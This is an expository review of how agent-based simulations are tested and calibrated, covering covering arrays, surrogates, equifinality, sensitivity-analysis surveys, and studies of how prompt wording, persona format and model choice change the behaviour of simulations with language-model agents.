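They report balanced accuracy, the average of the forest's accuracy in each class, which prevents a common class from dominating the score. It was 95 to 97 per cent for predicting whether unhappiness would vary little at the end of a run, and at least 95 per cent for predicting whether it would settle relative to its average. The forest was less accurate at predicting the average itself, with balanced accuracy of 91.6 per cent for four categories, 87.8 for six and 76.7 for ten. With ten categories, it predicted only the lowest and highest adequately.

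The test configurations were new, but every pair of values in them had already appeared in training, so the forest was interpolating within a well-covered space rather than predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar one. The experiment also does not show how much the covering array contributed, because Olsen and colleagues did not train a forest on 33,551 random configurations for comparison. The evaporation rate alone accounted for over half the total importance in the first two tasks, and a random sample would also have covered that parameter well.

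### Where the guarantee stops

A covering array guarantees coverage only for combinations of the listed values. The diffusion rate in Heat Bugs moves in steps of 0.1, so both arrays would miss a failure confined to rates between 0.12 and 0.18. Listing more values closes such gaps but requires more configurations, because an array needs at least as many configurations as there are combinations of values from its *t* longest lists. Ten values per parameter require at least 100 configurations for *t* = 2 and 1,000 for *t* = 3. A hundred values per parameter require at least 10,000 and 1,000,000, respectively.

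Random variation between runs also weakens the guarantee. If a pair of values leads to failure in one run out of ten and appears in only one configuration, running that configuration with four seeds will miss the failure 66 per cent of the time. Pairs are tested more often when their parameters have short lists of values. Heat Bugs has 11 diffusion rates and 100 evaporation rates, which make 1,100 pairs, so each pair appears about 30 times in the smaller array and gets about 120 runs.

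A covering array is not guaranteed to include any particular combination of more than *t* parameters. With five values per parameter, the six-parameter failure region is one combination out of 15,625, and an array with *t* = 2 or 3 is about as likely to contain it as a random sample of the same size. Guaranteeing its inclusion requires *t* = 6 and at least 15,625 configurations. Covering arrays came from software testing, where a few settings are often enough to trigger a fault. It is not known whether failures in agent-based models also depend on so few parameters, and the Heat Bugs results give some reason for doubt. Olsen and colleagues conclude that pairs of values cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

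### Language models that choose the next run

Several studies from 2026 use a large language model to choose which simulations to run. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) calls this an informal version of the adaptive loop, in which the language model's reading of past results replaces the surrogate. Unlike an ordinary surrogate, the language model can also use a written description of the simulation. But the method has no explicit setting for balancing exploring against refining, and the search is not guaranteed to converge.

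Language models often choose familiar designs when the choice is left to them. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), an agent without a surrogate usually tried the corners and centre of the space and then optimised one variable at a time. It did well on standard test functions, partly because it could recognise them. A surrogate helped it to explore systematically on randomly generated functions, which it could not recognise. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing exploration, and its results support combining a surrogate with a language model over using the language model alone.

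In other cases the designers prescribed the sampling pattern. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-4o, by then an old model, change one parameter at a time in a simulation of drug crystallisation. The researchers compared the system with versions that had no simulation, but not with a parameter scan. In one example the agents compared cooling rates of 3.0 and 5.25 degrees an hour, found larger crystals at the higher rate, and recommended an even higher rate, which they had not simulated. In *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces Using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations*, Vishwasrao, Giral and colleagues (2026) had agents study the flow past two cylinders by varying only the spacing between them. The agents divided the range of spacings into equal windows and filled each one, evaluating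 41 spacings and about 1,600 combinations of spacing and measuring point. A short conventional program could have produced the same pattern.

*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) tested seven language models, three times each, on fitting four parameters of a particle simulation to three targets. The models changed more than one parameter in 43 of their 62 steps. Nineteen of the 21 sessions ended in one region, which spanned 15 to 38 per cent of each parameter's range. This agreement is reassuring for calibration, but it means that running more sessions or adding other language models may do little to widen the coverage of a search.

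A fair comparison between a language-model agent and ordinary search methods has to give both the same help. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) gives its agent and each comparison method 300 evaluations of an energy system. A validator screens the agent's designs before simulation, but random search and a standard surrogate-based search use evaluations on designs that cannot work. Another comparison method keeps the agent's rule for accepting changes but replaces the language model with random moves. Comparing the agent with this method isolates what the language model adds much better than a comparison with no search at all.

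### What an accurate surrogate can hide

A surrogate predicts only the outputs it was trained to predict. Saves and colleagues' network distinguishes three outcomes for the foxes and bandicoots. If both species survive but nearly die out every few years, it classifies the outcome as coexistence. A modeller who has stored the full results can train another surrogate to predict the size of these population swings without running the model again. But with adaptive sampling, the stored runs will be concentrated where the original output was uncertain, which may be far from the configurations with the largest swings.

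A surrogate can have high accuracy and still miss failures that it was built to predict. If 1 per cent of configurations fail, a surrogate that never predicts failure is 99 per cent accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent, but even a surrogate with high balanced accuracy can miss failures. At the same failure rate, a surrogate that is right about 96 per cent of failing configurations and 96 per cent of sound ones would flag 492 out of 10,000, of which 96 really fail. Running the simulation on all 492 soon separates the real failures from the false alarms. The four failures that the surrogate missed are among the 9,508 configurations that it passed, which nobody has a reason to run.

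A smaller region may not affect the surrogate's test score at all. A test set of 1,000 random runs has a 94 per cent chance of containing no configuration from the six-parameter region, and the training set may contain none either. If neither set contains one, all the surrogate's trees predict ordinary behaviour in that region, and the surrogate passes its test.

The rule of three applies only to random runs of the model that finish without failures. Making more surrogate predictions therefore does not lower the rule's upper bound on the failure rate, however accurate the surrogate is, so part of the budget is worth reserving for random runs of the model.

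## Computing power, the number of parameters and what modellers test

Every method described so far is a way to make the best use of a limited number of runs of a given model. When computing becomes cheaper, a modeller can run the same model more times or build a bigger one. Critics of large simulations suspect that modellers usually build the bigger model, and so end up with more adjustable parameters than they can test.

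This suspicion combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that models have grown because runs take little computing time, and the second is that testing has not kept up with that growth.

### Whether cheap runs made models grow

The best evidence that models have grown would be a yearly count of the adjustable parameters in published models, but none seems to exist, so the claim rests on argument and individual cases. Saltelli and colleagues write that computing power and plentiful data have made models increasingly complex, and mention large climate and economic models, but give no figures. Carrella (2021), in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, suggests that modellers want complicated models that they can still fit to data, so a fitting method that needs fewer runs lets them build a bigger and slower model without using more computing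 time. Faster runs would have the same effect.

In *Seven Problems with Massive Simulation Models for Policy Decision-Making*, Grüne-Yanoff distinguishes massive simulation models from abstract ones. Modellers who build massive models add detail until they run out of computing capacity, while those who build abstract models stop earlier to keep them simple or transparent. Faster computers should therefore make massive models larger but change abstract ones little.

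His examples are two models of a smallpox outbreak. The massive one, published in 2004, simulates Portland, Oregon, with 1.5 million people and about 181,000 locations, and takes people's movements from a traffic simulator based on census data. The abstract one simulates imaginary towns with 6,000 or 50,000 people in total. Each town has one school and one workplace, and all the towns share a hospital. The abstract model appeared later, in 2006, so the computing power for a bigger model already existed. Mark-0 is likewise a simplified version of an earlier model. In the early 1970s, when computing was expensive, World3 already had more parameter combinations than anyone could run. Cheap computing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large model, though it may make large models more common.

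A model's size is also different from its number of adjustable parameters. Each of Portland's simulated residents has an age, a home and an occupation, but these come from the census and nobody adjusts them to improve the fit. Faster computers mainly allow more agents, places and time steps. New parameters come with new mechanisms, and many need values that nobody has measured. The Portland team had no data on how close people in the same building come to one another, so they used occupancy rates they called "nothing more than reasonable guesses". They also assumed that health workers would trace the contacts of 80 per cent of listed patients a day, up to a limit of 1,000 or 10,000, and described these numbers as probably unrealistic.

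### What a thousandfold gain in computing buys

As with Norton's grid, a much faster computer allows only a few more parameters. If each parameter has ten values, a computer 1,000 times as fast can run a full grid over nine parameters in the time the slower one took for six, because each added parameter multiplies the number of runs by ten. Adding ten parameters would require a computer ten billion times as fast, so even modest growth in the number of parameters outpaces what modellers can test with full grids.

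The result is different for random sampling, because the rule of three does not involve the number of parameters. A thousand times as many runs without a failure lower the limit on the failure region's share of the space by a factor of a thousand. If the failures don't depend on the added parameters, the faster computer more than makes up for the growth. If they occur only when each new parameter lies in a particular fifth of its range, the gain makes up for four new parameters (5⁴ = 625) but not five (5⁵ = 3,125). Whether growth in the number of parameters outpaces random sampling therefore depends on the effective dimension of the failures.

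All these figures assume that a run of the larger model takes no more computation than a run of the smaller one. If computation is proportional to the number of agents, a thousand times as many agents use up the whole thousandfold gain in computing power, and the modeller can do no more runs than before, even though the model is larger. If every agent interacts with every other, computation grows with roughly the square of the number of agents, so about 32 times as many agents use up the same gain.

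Cheap computing has allowed some modellers to explore more widely. Olsen and colleagues ran nearly four million configurations of Heat Bugs just to test a surrogate, and the NIST team ran Koala 100,000 times in search of failures.

### What more runs cannot settle

Modellers often have to estimate parameters that nobody can measure directly. They do this by calibrating the model, which requires observations of the real system as well as simulation runs. Faster computers don't supply more of these observations.

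Suppose that *x* is the load on some system, *y* is the delay it causes, and the model is

*y* = *abx* + *c* × max(0, *x* − 10).

The last term is zero up to a load of 10 and adds *c* for each further unit. All the observations come from loads up to 10, and in each the delay is exactly twice the load. Calibration therefore fixes only the product *ab*, at 2. The values *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 fit perfectly, as do *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.5, and *c* can take any value. This is equifinality, in which different parameter values fit the same data equally well. A parameter is unidentifiable if the data can't determine its value.

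A modeller who only wants to predict delays does not need to know *a* and *b* separately, because the prediction depends on their product. The separate values matter for a policy that raises *a* by 1, because *ab* then rises from 2 to 4 if *a* was 1, but only to 2.5 if *a* was 4.

The value of *c* matters once the load goes beyond the observed range. At *x* = 20, the model predicts a delay of 40 if *c* = 0 and 90 if *c* = 5. If users count any delay over 60 as a failure, only the second of these equally good fits predicts one. Ten thousand more observations at loads up to 10 would not help choose between them, and searching with a faster computer would only find more fits that are just as good. If a modeller reports a single best fit, its value of *c* is whichever one the search happened to reach.

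Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model with many parameters matches the random errors in the data. Suppose the true delay at load *x* is 2*x*, and someone measures it at loads of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 with errors of +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. A model with one parameter, *y* = *kx*, fits best at *k* = 2.03 and misses each point by about 1. A polynomial with five coefficients passes through all five points. At a load of 12, where the true delay is 24, the one-parameter model predicts 24.3 and the polynomial predicts 55.

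Grüne-Yanoff uses overfitting as an argument against a general preference for massive models. With a small or medium-sized sample, adding parameters beyond some point makes a model match the real system less closely, and with a large sample it brings little improvement. He leaves open whether the Portland model is overfitted.

Modellers can detect overfitting by holding back some of the data. If they hold back the middle point, a cubic through the other four misses it by 2.7, while the one-parameter model misses it by 1. The same check can't reveal the problem with *c*, because the held-back observations also come from loads up to 10. Equifinality is therefore easier to overlook than overfitting, and a system may well fail under the unusual loads that nobody has yet observed.

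### A flood-risk model with four parameters

In *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, Srikrishnan and Keller (2018) measured how much data a very small agent-based model needs. Households in an imaginary riverside settlement decide each year whether to abandon their homes. In the simpler version, the decision depends on how often the river has flooded the house in the past ten years. This version has three parameters: a baseline, a flood coefficient and the chance that somebody moves into an empty house. The fuller version adds a fourth, the effect of empty plots next door.

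They generated artificial data with the fuller version, so they knew the true parameter values, and then tried to recover those values by Bayesian calibration, which starts with a probability distribution for each parameter (a prior) and narrows it as far as the data allow. The data sets covered 25, 50 or 100 houses over 10, 25 or 50 years. With 25 houses, even 50 years of data did not constrain the four-parameter model, whereas small data sets were enough for the three-parameter one. Adding houses generally helped more than adding years.

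One difficulty is that the parameters can compensate for one another. The yearly chance that a household leaves is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

*z* = baseline + flood coefficient × flood frequency + neighbour coefficient × share of empty plots next door.

The true values were −6, 20 and 4. A house that has flooded once in ten years and has half its neighbours gone has *z* = −6 + 2 + 2 = −2, or a 12 per cent chance. A flood coefficient of 30 and a neighbour coefficient of 2 give the same chance. Houses in other situations can separate these two sets of values. A house that has never flooded but has half its neighbours gone has a 1.8 per cent chance with the true values and a 0.7 per cent chance with the others. More houses probably help because they include more such situations. In the calibrated model, the two coefficients had a correlation of −0.66, so a higher value of one usually went with a lower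 value of the other.

The type of data mattered too. When the data included only the total number of empty houses each year, the estimates of some key parameters stayed close to the priors, even with 100 houses and 50 years. There was also essentially no evidence for the effect of neighbours in a formal comparison, although that effect had helped to generate the data. With separate records for each house, 50 houses over ten years were enough to provide strong evidence for it. Each calibration ran for 150,000 steps, so computing power was not the obstacle.

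The experiment was easier than real calibration in one respect, because the four-parameter model itself had generated the data. The experiment also used only one model and one artificial river, so it shows that four parameters can be too many for a data set of realistic size, but not how often this happens.

### Recovering known parameters in 41 models

Carrella ran a similar test on 41 simulation models, 21 of them agent-based. He ran each model with random parameter values and held back some of the runs. Nine estimation algorithms then tried to recover the parameter values of those runs from their output. The score for each parameter is

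1 − (the algorithm's total error) / (the total error from always guessing the parameter's average).

A score of 0 means that the algorithm did no better than this guess, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

No algorithm was best for every parameter. The most successful, a version of the random forest, gave the best estimates for 77 of the 226 parameters that at least one algorithm could recover to some extent. Using the best algorithm for a parameter instead of the worst raised the score by 0.323 on average, but using 5,000 runs instead of 1,250 raised it by only 0.037. A fourfold increase in computing therefore did very little to improve the calibration of models of this size.

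Ten of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter for which every algorithm scored below 0.1. Carrella also used a looser threshold of 0.3, the best score any algorithm reached on a standard example of an unidentifiable model. Fourteen agent-based models had a parameter below this threshold according to the paper's text, but 15 did according to its table.

The causes varied. In the Artificial Anasazi model, fertility depends on both a base rate and a maximum fertile age, which are hard to separate using only population size, like *a* and *b* above. In a COVID model, the share of people with N95 masks ranged only from 0 to 5 per cent, too little to alter the epidemic noticeably. In an Ebola model, the ability to trace cases hardly affected the output because the effectiveness of a serum and the delay in giving it mattered far more. Tracing might matter much more in an outbreak with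 no serum, so a parameter with little effect under one set of conditions may not be safe to ignore under others.

The table offers little evidence that larger models have a higher share of unidentifiable parameters. In the eight agent-based models with five or more estimated parameters, 19 of the 53 estimated parameters (36 per cent) scored below 0.3, compared with 14 of 45 (31 per cent) in the 13 smaller models. None of the models has more than 11 estimated parameters, so the comparison can't show whether the share is higher in models with hundreds.

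Carrella expects more failures in applied work, because real data are poorer than a model's own output. In a model of how fads spread within an organisation, for example, the test assumed that researchers could observe each employee's threshold for joining in. He recommends varying an unidentifiable parameter over a wide range in any sensitivity analysis, since data will never narrow that range. For such parameters, calibration does little to shrink the space left to explore.

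He also describes how growth could outpace testing. Some fitting methods save runs by searching only for configurations that match one data set. To check such a method on artificial data with known parameters, a modeller has to repeat the search for every artificial data set. Comparing five such methods on 500 data sets, with 1,000 runs for each search, takes 2.5 million runs. Methods that learn from random configurations can all share one set of 1,000 runs. A modeller who uses an efficient search to fit the largest model that the available computing power allows may therefore have too little left to check whether the fitted values mean anything.

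### Starting simple or starting descriptive

The political scientist Robert Axelrod advised agent-based modellers to keep their assumptions simple, so that any complexity is in the results. A modeller can work out why a simple model produces a surprising result, which is much harder in a model with dozens of mechanisms. On this view, a modeller adds a mechanism only when the simpler model proves inadequate. Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss proposed starting instead with a model that describes the system as fully as the evidence allows, and removing parts when there is evidence that they aren't needed. The real system may not be simple, and a modeller who leaves something out at the start may never learn that it mattered.

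Srikrishnan and Keller favour starting simple and adding complexity when the data support it, but their results show a weakness in that rule. The three-parameter model was easy to constrain, but it was wrong because it left out the effect of neighbours. Calibration compensated by making households too sensitive to floods, and the model then predicted too many empty houses in later years. A modeller who had only the yearly totals and followed the rule strictly would never have added the neighbour effect, because those data did not support it.

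To simplify a descriptive model, a modeller needs to know which parts are dispensable. Sensitivity analysis can help, and *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists identifying factors that a modeller can fix or remove as one use of the method. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, suggest replacing an assumption that takes a lot of computation with one that takes less if the output doesn't change. But a modeller who does this has to check more than ordinary output, as ten Broeke and colleagues' fishery model showed. Large models also make it hard to trace a result to its causes. Grüne-Yanoff takes up an argument about climate models from Lenhard and Winsberg, two philosophers of science, that the components exchange intermediate results throughout a run, so nobody can add up their separate contributions afterwards.

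Smallpox models provide evidence both for and against adding detail. A 2002 model used equations in which everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else. After an attack that infected 1,000 people, it predicted 560 deaths with mass vaccination and 110,000 if health workers vaccinated only the contacts they could trace. In the Portland model, which gives people realistic contacts, the corresponding figures were about 390 and 540 after a delay of four days. The added detail almost removed the case for mass vaccination. However, the abstract model also represents who meets whom, and tracing combined with hospital isolation held its outbreaks from a single case to fewer than 48 infections on average. The contacts seem to have mattered, and most of Portland's other details seem to have been unnecessary for this conclusion, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

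Grüne-Yanoff makes a similar point about behaviour during the outbreak. The Portland team tried three assumptions about when infectious people start staying at home: early, late or never. All the vaccination policies had similar results if infectious people stayed at home, but if they didn't, vaccinating a random part of the population was substantially worse than the alternatives. He argues that an abstract model could have shown this as well. A defender of the descriptive approach could reply that nobody knew which details were dispensable until someone had included them. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that some massive models give policymakers good reasons for a decision, and objects only to preferring them in general.

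The better starting point probably depends on the purpose. Forecasting requires parameter values, so a parameter that no data can determine is a drawback. A modeller looking for failures needs only a plausible range to sample from, and can include a suspected cause even if no data could determine its strength. In the checkerboard model, for example, a modeller who left out aging because nobody had measured it would have concluded that high tolerance prevents segregation.

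### How many modellers explore the input space

In their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues also surveyed how researchers test their models. They searched a database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. From the roughly 6,000 results, they took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, which came to 324 papers because some belonged to several areas. They discarded 44, most of which contained no relevant analysis or varied only one factor, and kept 280.

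They then recorded whether each analysis varied several factors together or one at a time. According to the abstract, 42 per cent of these highly cited papers failed to explore the input space properly, but in the main results 34 per cent varied one factor at a time, 41 per cent varied several together, and 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The 42 per cent probably comes from the appendix, where 215 of 512 classified analyses varied one factor at a time, with each paper counted once for every subject area it belongs to. The conclusion gives a range from over 20 to 65 per cent, depending on how one treats the unclear cases.

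An analysis meets the criterion if it varies factors together, even with very few runs, so the papers that passed may still have explored little of the parameter space. The criterion is too strict for linear models, where varying one factor at a time is enough, but only 7 per cent of the papers had a clearly linear model, while 61 per cent had a clearly nonlinear one.

The review has no category for agent-based models, so the 42 per cent can't be applied to them directly. The search also left out papers that never mentioned sensitivity analysis, many of which probably describe models that nobody tested. Such estimates vary greatly with the sample and the criterion. In 2016, for example, UABDivulga reported that Saltelli had found 96 per cent of published sensitivity analyses to be wrong.

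Borgonovo and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of agent-based models in two modelling journals, which found no serious sensitivity analysis in 88 per cent of papers from 2009 and 76 per cent from 2010. A 2018 survey of agent-based models of food supply chains found no sensitivity analysis in 28 per cent of papers, a basic one in 68 per cent and a more systematic one in 4 per cent. When Borgonovo and colleagues read papers that did include a sensitivity analysis, they found that most modellers varied a few preselected parameters one at a time to check that their main conclusion held. *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, a review of models that combine people and their environment, also found substantial gaps in systematic analysis.

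These surveys are good evidence that modellers test too little, at least up to 2018, but weak evidence that models are growing faster than testing, because none of the surveys compares large models with small ones or tracks the same field as its models grow. Saltelli and colleagues suggest five reasons for poor practice, none of them a shortage of computing: each discipline has its own habits, many researchers confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis, many lack the statistical training, good methods spread slowly, and a thorough analysis may reveal a wider range of outcomes than researchers want. If these are the main reasons, runs that need less computing will not improve testing much on their own. For a given number of runs, varying several parameters together takes no more computing than varying them one at a time.

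Counting numerical parameters also understates how much there is to test. Borgonovo and colleagues analysed the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of decisions in organisations. People, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move about a grid at random, and a decision can occur when a person, a solution and an opportunity meet. A modeller can change numbers, such as people's ability, or rules, such as whether a hierarchy limits who may take part in which decisions. When Borgonovo and colleagues varied both kinds of element together, a non-numerical element influenced the results most. Most of the modellers in their survey varied only numerical parameters, so they would have missed this. When a language model makes the agents' decisions, the wording of prompts and personas adds more non-numerical settings.

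## Experiments on simulations with language-model agents

When a language model makes the agents' decisions, the program no longer contains most of the rules for their behaviour. The modeller describes each agent and its situation in ordinary language, and the language model outputs an action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an agent has two parts, the language model and a harness, which is the code that builds the prompts, processes the outputs and keeps track of events.

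Language-model agents appeal to modellers because they offer richer behaviour with fewer hand-written rules. Schelling had to decide exactly when an agent was discontented and where it would move. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that language-model agents can remember, reason, argue and hold conversations, abilities that critics had long found missing from agent-based models. A modeller can use these agents to study how a rumour changes with retelling, without first writing rules for how people talk.

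But the modeller now has other things to set, including the wording of the instructions, the format of each agent's persona (the description of who it is and what it wants), the way the harness presents past events, the version of the language model, and the protocol for who acts when and who sees what. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts such choices into two groups. A design change alters the simulated system, for example by giving agents a longer memory. A representation change alters only how the harness presents the same system to the language model, for example by rewriting a persona as a list. Rule-based models have no real equivalent of the second group, since a tolerance of one half has the same effect however the programmer lays out the code.

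A simulation can also use rules for some behaviour and a language model for the rest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how much behaviour to leave to the language model as a central design question, and cites work favouring hybrids. A hybrid has fewer sentences to vary than a simulation in which the language model decides everything, but it brings back some of the numerical parameters.

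### Nearness and volume without a scale

Numeric parameters such as tolerance have an order and limits. A tolerance of 0.51 is close to 0.50, and both lie between 0 and 1. Personas have neither. One could count the words that differ between two personas, or ask people how similar they sound, but neither measure may reflect how differently the agents behave. Methods that learn from neighbouring configurations, such as adaptive sampling or the analysis of stiff directions, are therefore hard to apply. Model versions have no useful order either, because moving from an older version to a newer one isn't a small change along a scale that a modeller could extend.

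The share of the space that fails also loses its plain meaning, because one persona can be written in endless ways. A modeller can restore a meaning by fixing a procedure that produces texts, such as a program that rewrites the persona, and sampling from it at random. If 60 independent rewrites, with one run each, show no failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, on the chance of failure with a new rewrite. That limit applies only to texts from the same procedure, not to personas written in another style.

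Repeating a run exactly is also harder. In the simulations in *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the seed fixes the initial environment but not the random sampling of the language model's text. Two runs with the same settings and seed can therefore differ.

### One persona in three formats

The first experiment by Ye and colleagues is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The team ran every condition 30 times with each of four language models.

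The persona is an instruction to maximise long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent, and adapt strategy. The team wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a two-column table. When two GPT-5.2 agents with the prose persona played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time. They cooperated about 97 per cent of the time with the table and 23.0 per cent with the list, which is 75.2 percentage points lower than with the prose (95 per cent confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The interval reflects variation between runs with the prose and list versions, and does not cover other ways of writing the persona.

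The list does not copy the prose exactly. For instance, it turns a closing remark about staying competitive into a separate instruction. Such differences can't fully explain the result for GPT-5.2, because the table contains the same four instructions as the list, word for word, with a label beside each. They may explain more of the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the list and the table gave nearly the same cooperation rate, about 36 points lower than the prose did.

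The team also varied the framing of the game (neutral, moral or risk-based) and the format in which agents saw earlier rounds. The table gives the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced between two language-model agents. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Language model | Persona format | Game framing | Memory format |
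|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

The asterisks are weak evidence of stability. Changing the memory format shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's results by up to 13.8 points, more than twice the significant difference for GPT-5.2. The Gemini difference was not significant, presumably because the results varied too much between runs for 30 runs to be enough.

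Comparing the framing and persona experiments also suggests that the prompt's text has a large effect on cooperation. In the framing experiment, which used the prose persona throughout, moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points over neutral wording. Cooperation under neutral wording therefore cannot have exceeded 80.7 per cent, yet agents with the same persona and payoffs reached 98.2 per cent in the persona experiment. Some other difference between the prompts presumably explains the gap of at least 17.5 points. For example, agents are told to maximise their total points in the neutral framing but to choose a reasonable action in the standard prompt.

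The program could also affect the results, because it records a defection if it can't read an agent's reply after one retry. A format that led to more unreadable replies would therefore appear to reduce cooperation, even if the agents' decisions were the same. Anyone repeating the experiment should count these cases separately.

### From a fixed opponent to a second language model

To find out how interaction changes the effect, Ye and colleagues also had each agent play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one (tit-for-tat) copies its opponent's previous move. For each program *o*, they measured the change Δₒ in the agent's cooperation rate when the persona format changed, and then calculated

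*A* = |Δ| between two language-model agents − ¼ Σ |Δₒ|.

A positive *A* means the format matters more when language-model agents play each other than when they play fixed opponents. Changing the format from prose to a list gave a positive *A* in three models and a negative *A* in DeepSeek V3.2. Changing it from prose to a table gave a different pattern. The figures below are in percentage points.

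| Change in persona and opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list, fixed opponents | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Prose to list, second language-model agent | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Prose to table, fixed opponents | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Prose to table, second language-model agent | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

With the table, interaction damped the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, amplified it in Gemini 2.5 Flash and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek V3.2. So the pattern of amplification in three models and damping in one does not hold for those models in general. A modeller who tested GPT-5.2 only against fixed opponents would have concluded that the table was the more disruptive format, although it changed almost nothing when two agents interacted.

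However, *A* does not isolate the effect of interaction. Both personas change when two language-model agents play each other, but only one changes when an agent plays a fixed opponent. The agent is also told either that its opponent follows a fixed policy or that it faces another model-driven player with the same prompt framing, and the second description might by itself encourage cooperation. Changing the persona of only one of the two agents would help separate these explanations.

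Zheng and colleagues give a small example of why tests on individual agents can't show how a group will behave. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first player always repeats their choice. If the second player sees that choice, a human copies it and a language model does the opposite. Viewed individually, humans and models look identical, because every player chooses 1 half the time in both rounds. Yet revealing the first player's choice raises second-round agreement from 50 to 100 per cent among humans and cuts it from 50 per cent to zero among models.

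### A hundred agents on a social network

The second experiment by Ye and colleagues simulates an echo chamber, a network in which people mostly engage with those who share their views. It has 100 agents and lasts 15 rounds. Each agent has a fixed position on AI regulation, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. When active, it sees recent posts by its neighbours and may post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main measure is stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact across positions as often as they would by chance and 1 if they interact only with agents who hold the same position.

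The representation change, again from a bulleted persona to prose, lowered assortativity by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had no significant effect on assortativity with Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The raw share of interactions that stayed within a group changed significantly with all four models. It fell by 5.1 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and 2.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose by 1.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.2 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Whether prose strengthens or weakens the echo chamber therefore depends on the language model.

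With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions under the two formats, but the same target in only 55.1 per cent. This suggests that the format changed whom the agents answered more than what they did. However, the 55.1 per cent figure understates agreement, because the calculation counts two decisions without a target, such as two original posts, as a disagreement. Runs that use the same format would also diverge, so the figure needs to be compared with the agreement between pairs of such runs.

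The design changes had more consistent effects. Raising the probability that an agent is active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity in all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. Doubling the agents' memory from two rounds to four increased it by 0.063 to 0.092 in three models, but not in GPT-5.2. Doubling the number of posts that agents could see, from five to ten, changed it by at most 0.015. With GPT-5.2, rewriting the persona had nearly three times the effect of raising the activity probability.

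### The combinations that nobody ran

Ye and colleagues varied one choice at a time within each model, which leaves most combinations untested, as it does with numerical parameters. Their results suggest that combinations matter, because the effect of a persona's format depends on the language model and the opponent. Moral framing raised GPT-5.2's cooperation when the persona was written in prose. When the persona was written as a list, cooperation was only 23 per cent, so adding moral framing to the list might have a much larger effect, or none.

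A full test of the game's settings would be feasible. Three persona formats, three framings, four memory formats and four models make 144 combinations. Running each combination 30 times would take 4,320 runs, or 86,400 decisions, since each run has two agents and ten rounds. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline would cover only 8 (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) of the 36 combinations of persona, framing and memory format for each model, or 32 of the 144 overall.

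A covering array could do better with fewer cells. Sixteen cells are enough to include every pair of values from any two of the four settings, and they take 480 runs. Covering arrays suit language-model agents well because they need only a list of values for each setting, with no order or distance between the values. But a bad result in one cell does not show which pair of values caused it.

The echo chamber simulation is far more demanding to test. The team tried two values each for persona format, activity, memory and feed size, three levels of initial clustering in the network, and four ways of assigning its best-connected positions. With four models, this gives 768 combinations and 23,040 runs. An average run takes about 600 decisions, so a full test needs about 14 million.

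### Other tests of models, prompts and populations

Zheng and colleagues tested whether simulations reproduce the results of 30 classic experiments on people. Each simulation has two versions that differ in one social factor. The score is the share of simulated effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.453, with 66.0 per cent of effects in the right direction and 20.7 per cent in the wrong direction. The others scored between 0.140 and 0.307.

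Using GLM-5.3, the team then tried five paraphrases of the instruction that sets the agent's role. The worst lowered the score to 0.220 and the best raised it to 0.593. The best and worst of five would differ somewhat by chance alone, so this range probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary rewording. A researcher who reported only the best of the five could make the simulation look better than it is, and would need new experiments to find out how much of the gain was real.

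Increasing the number of agents had no significant effect on the score, which was 0.427 with 1.5 times as many agents and 0.520 with twice as many. But the confidence interval for doubling the population runs from a fall of 0.120 to a rise of 0.267, so doubling it could still change the score by more than the best paraphrase improved it.

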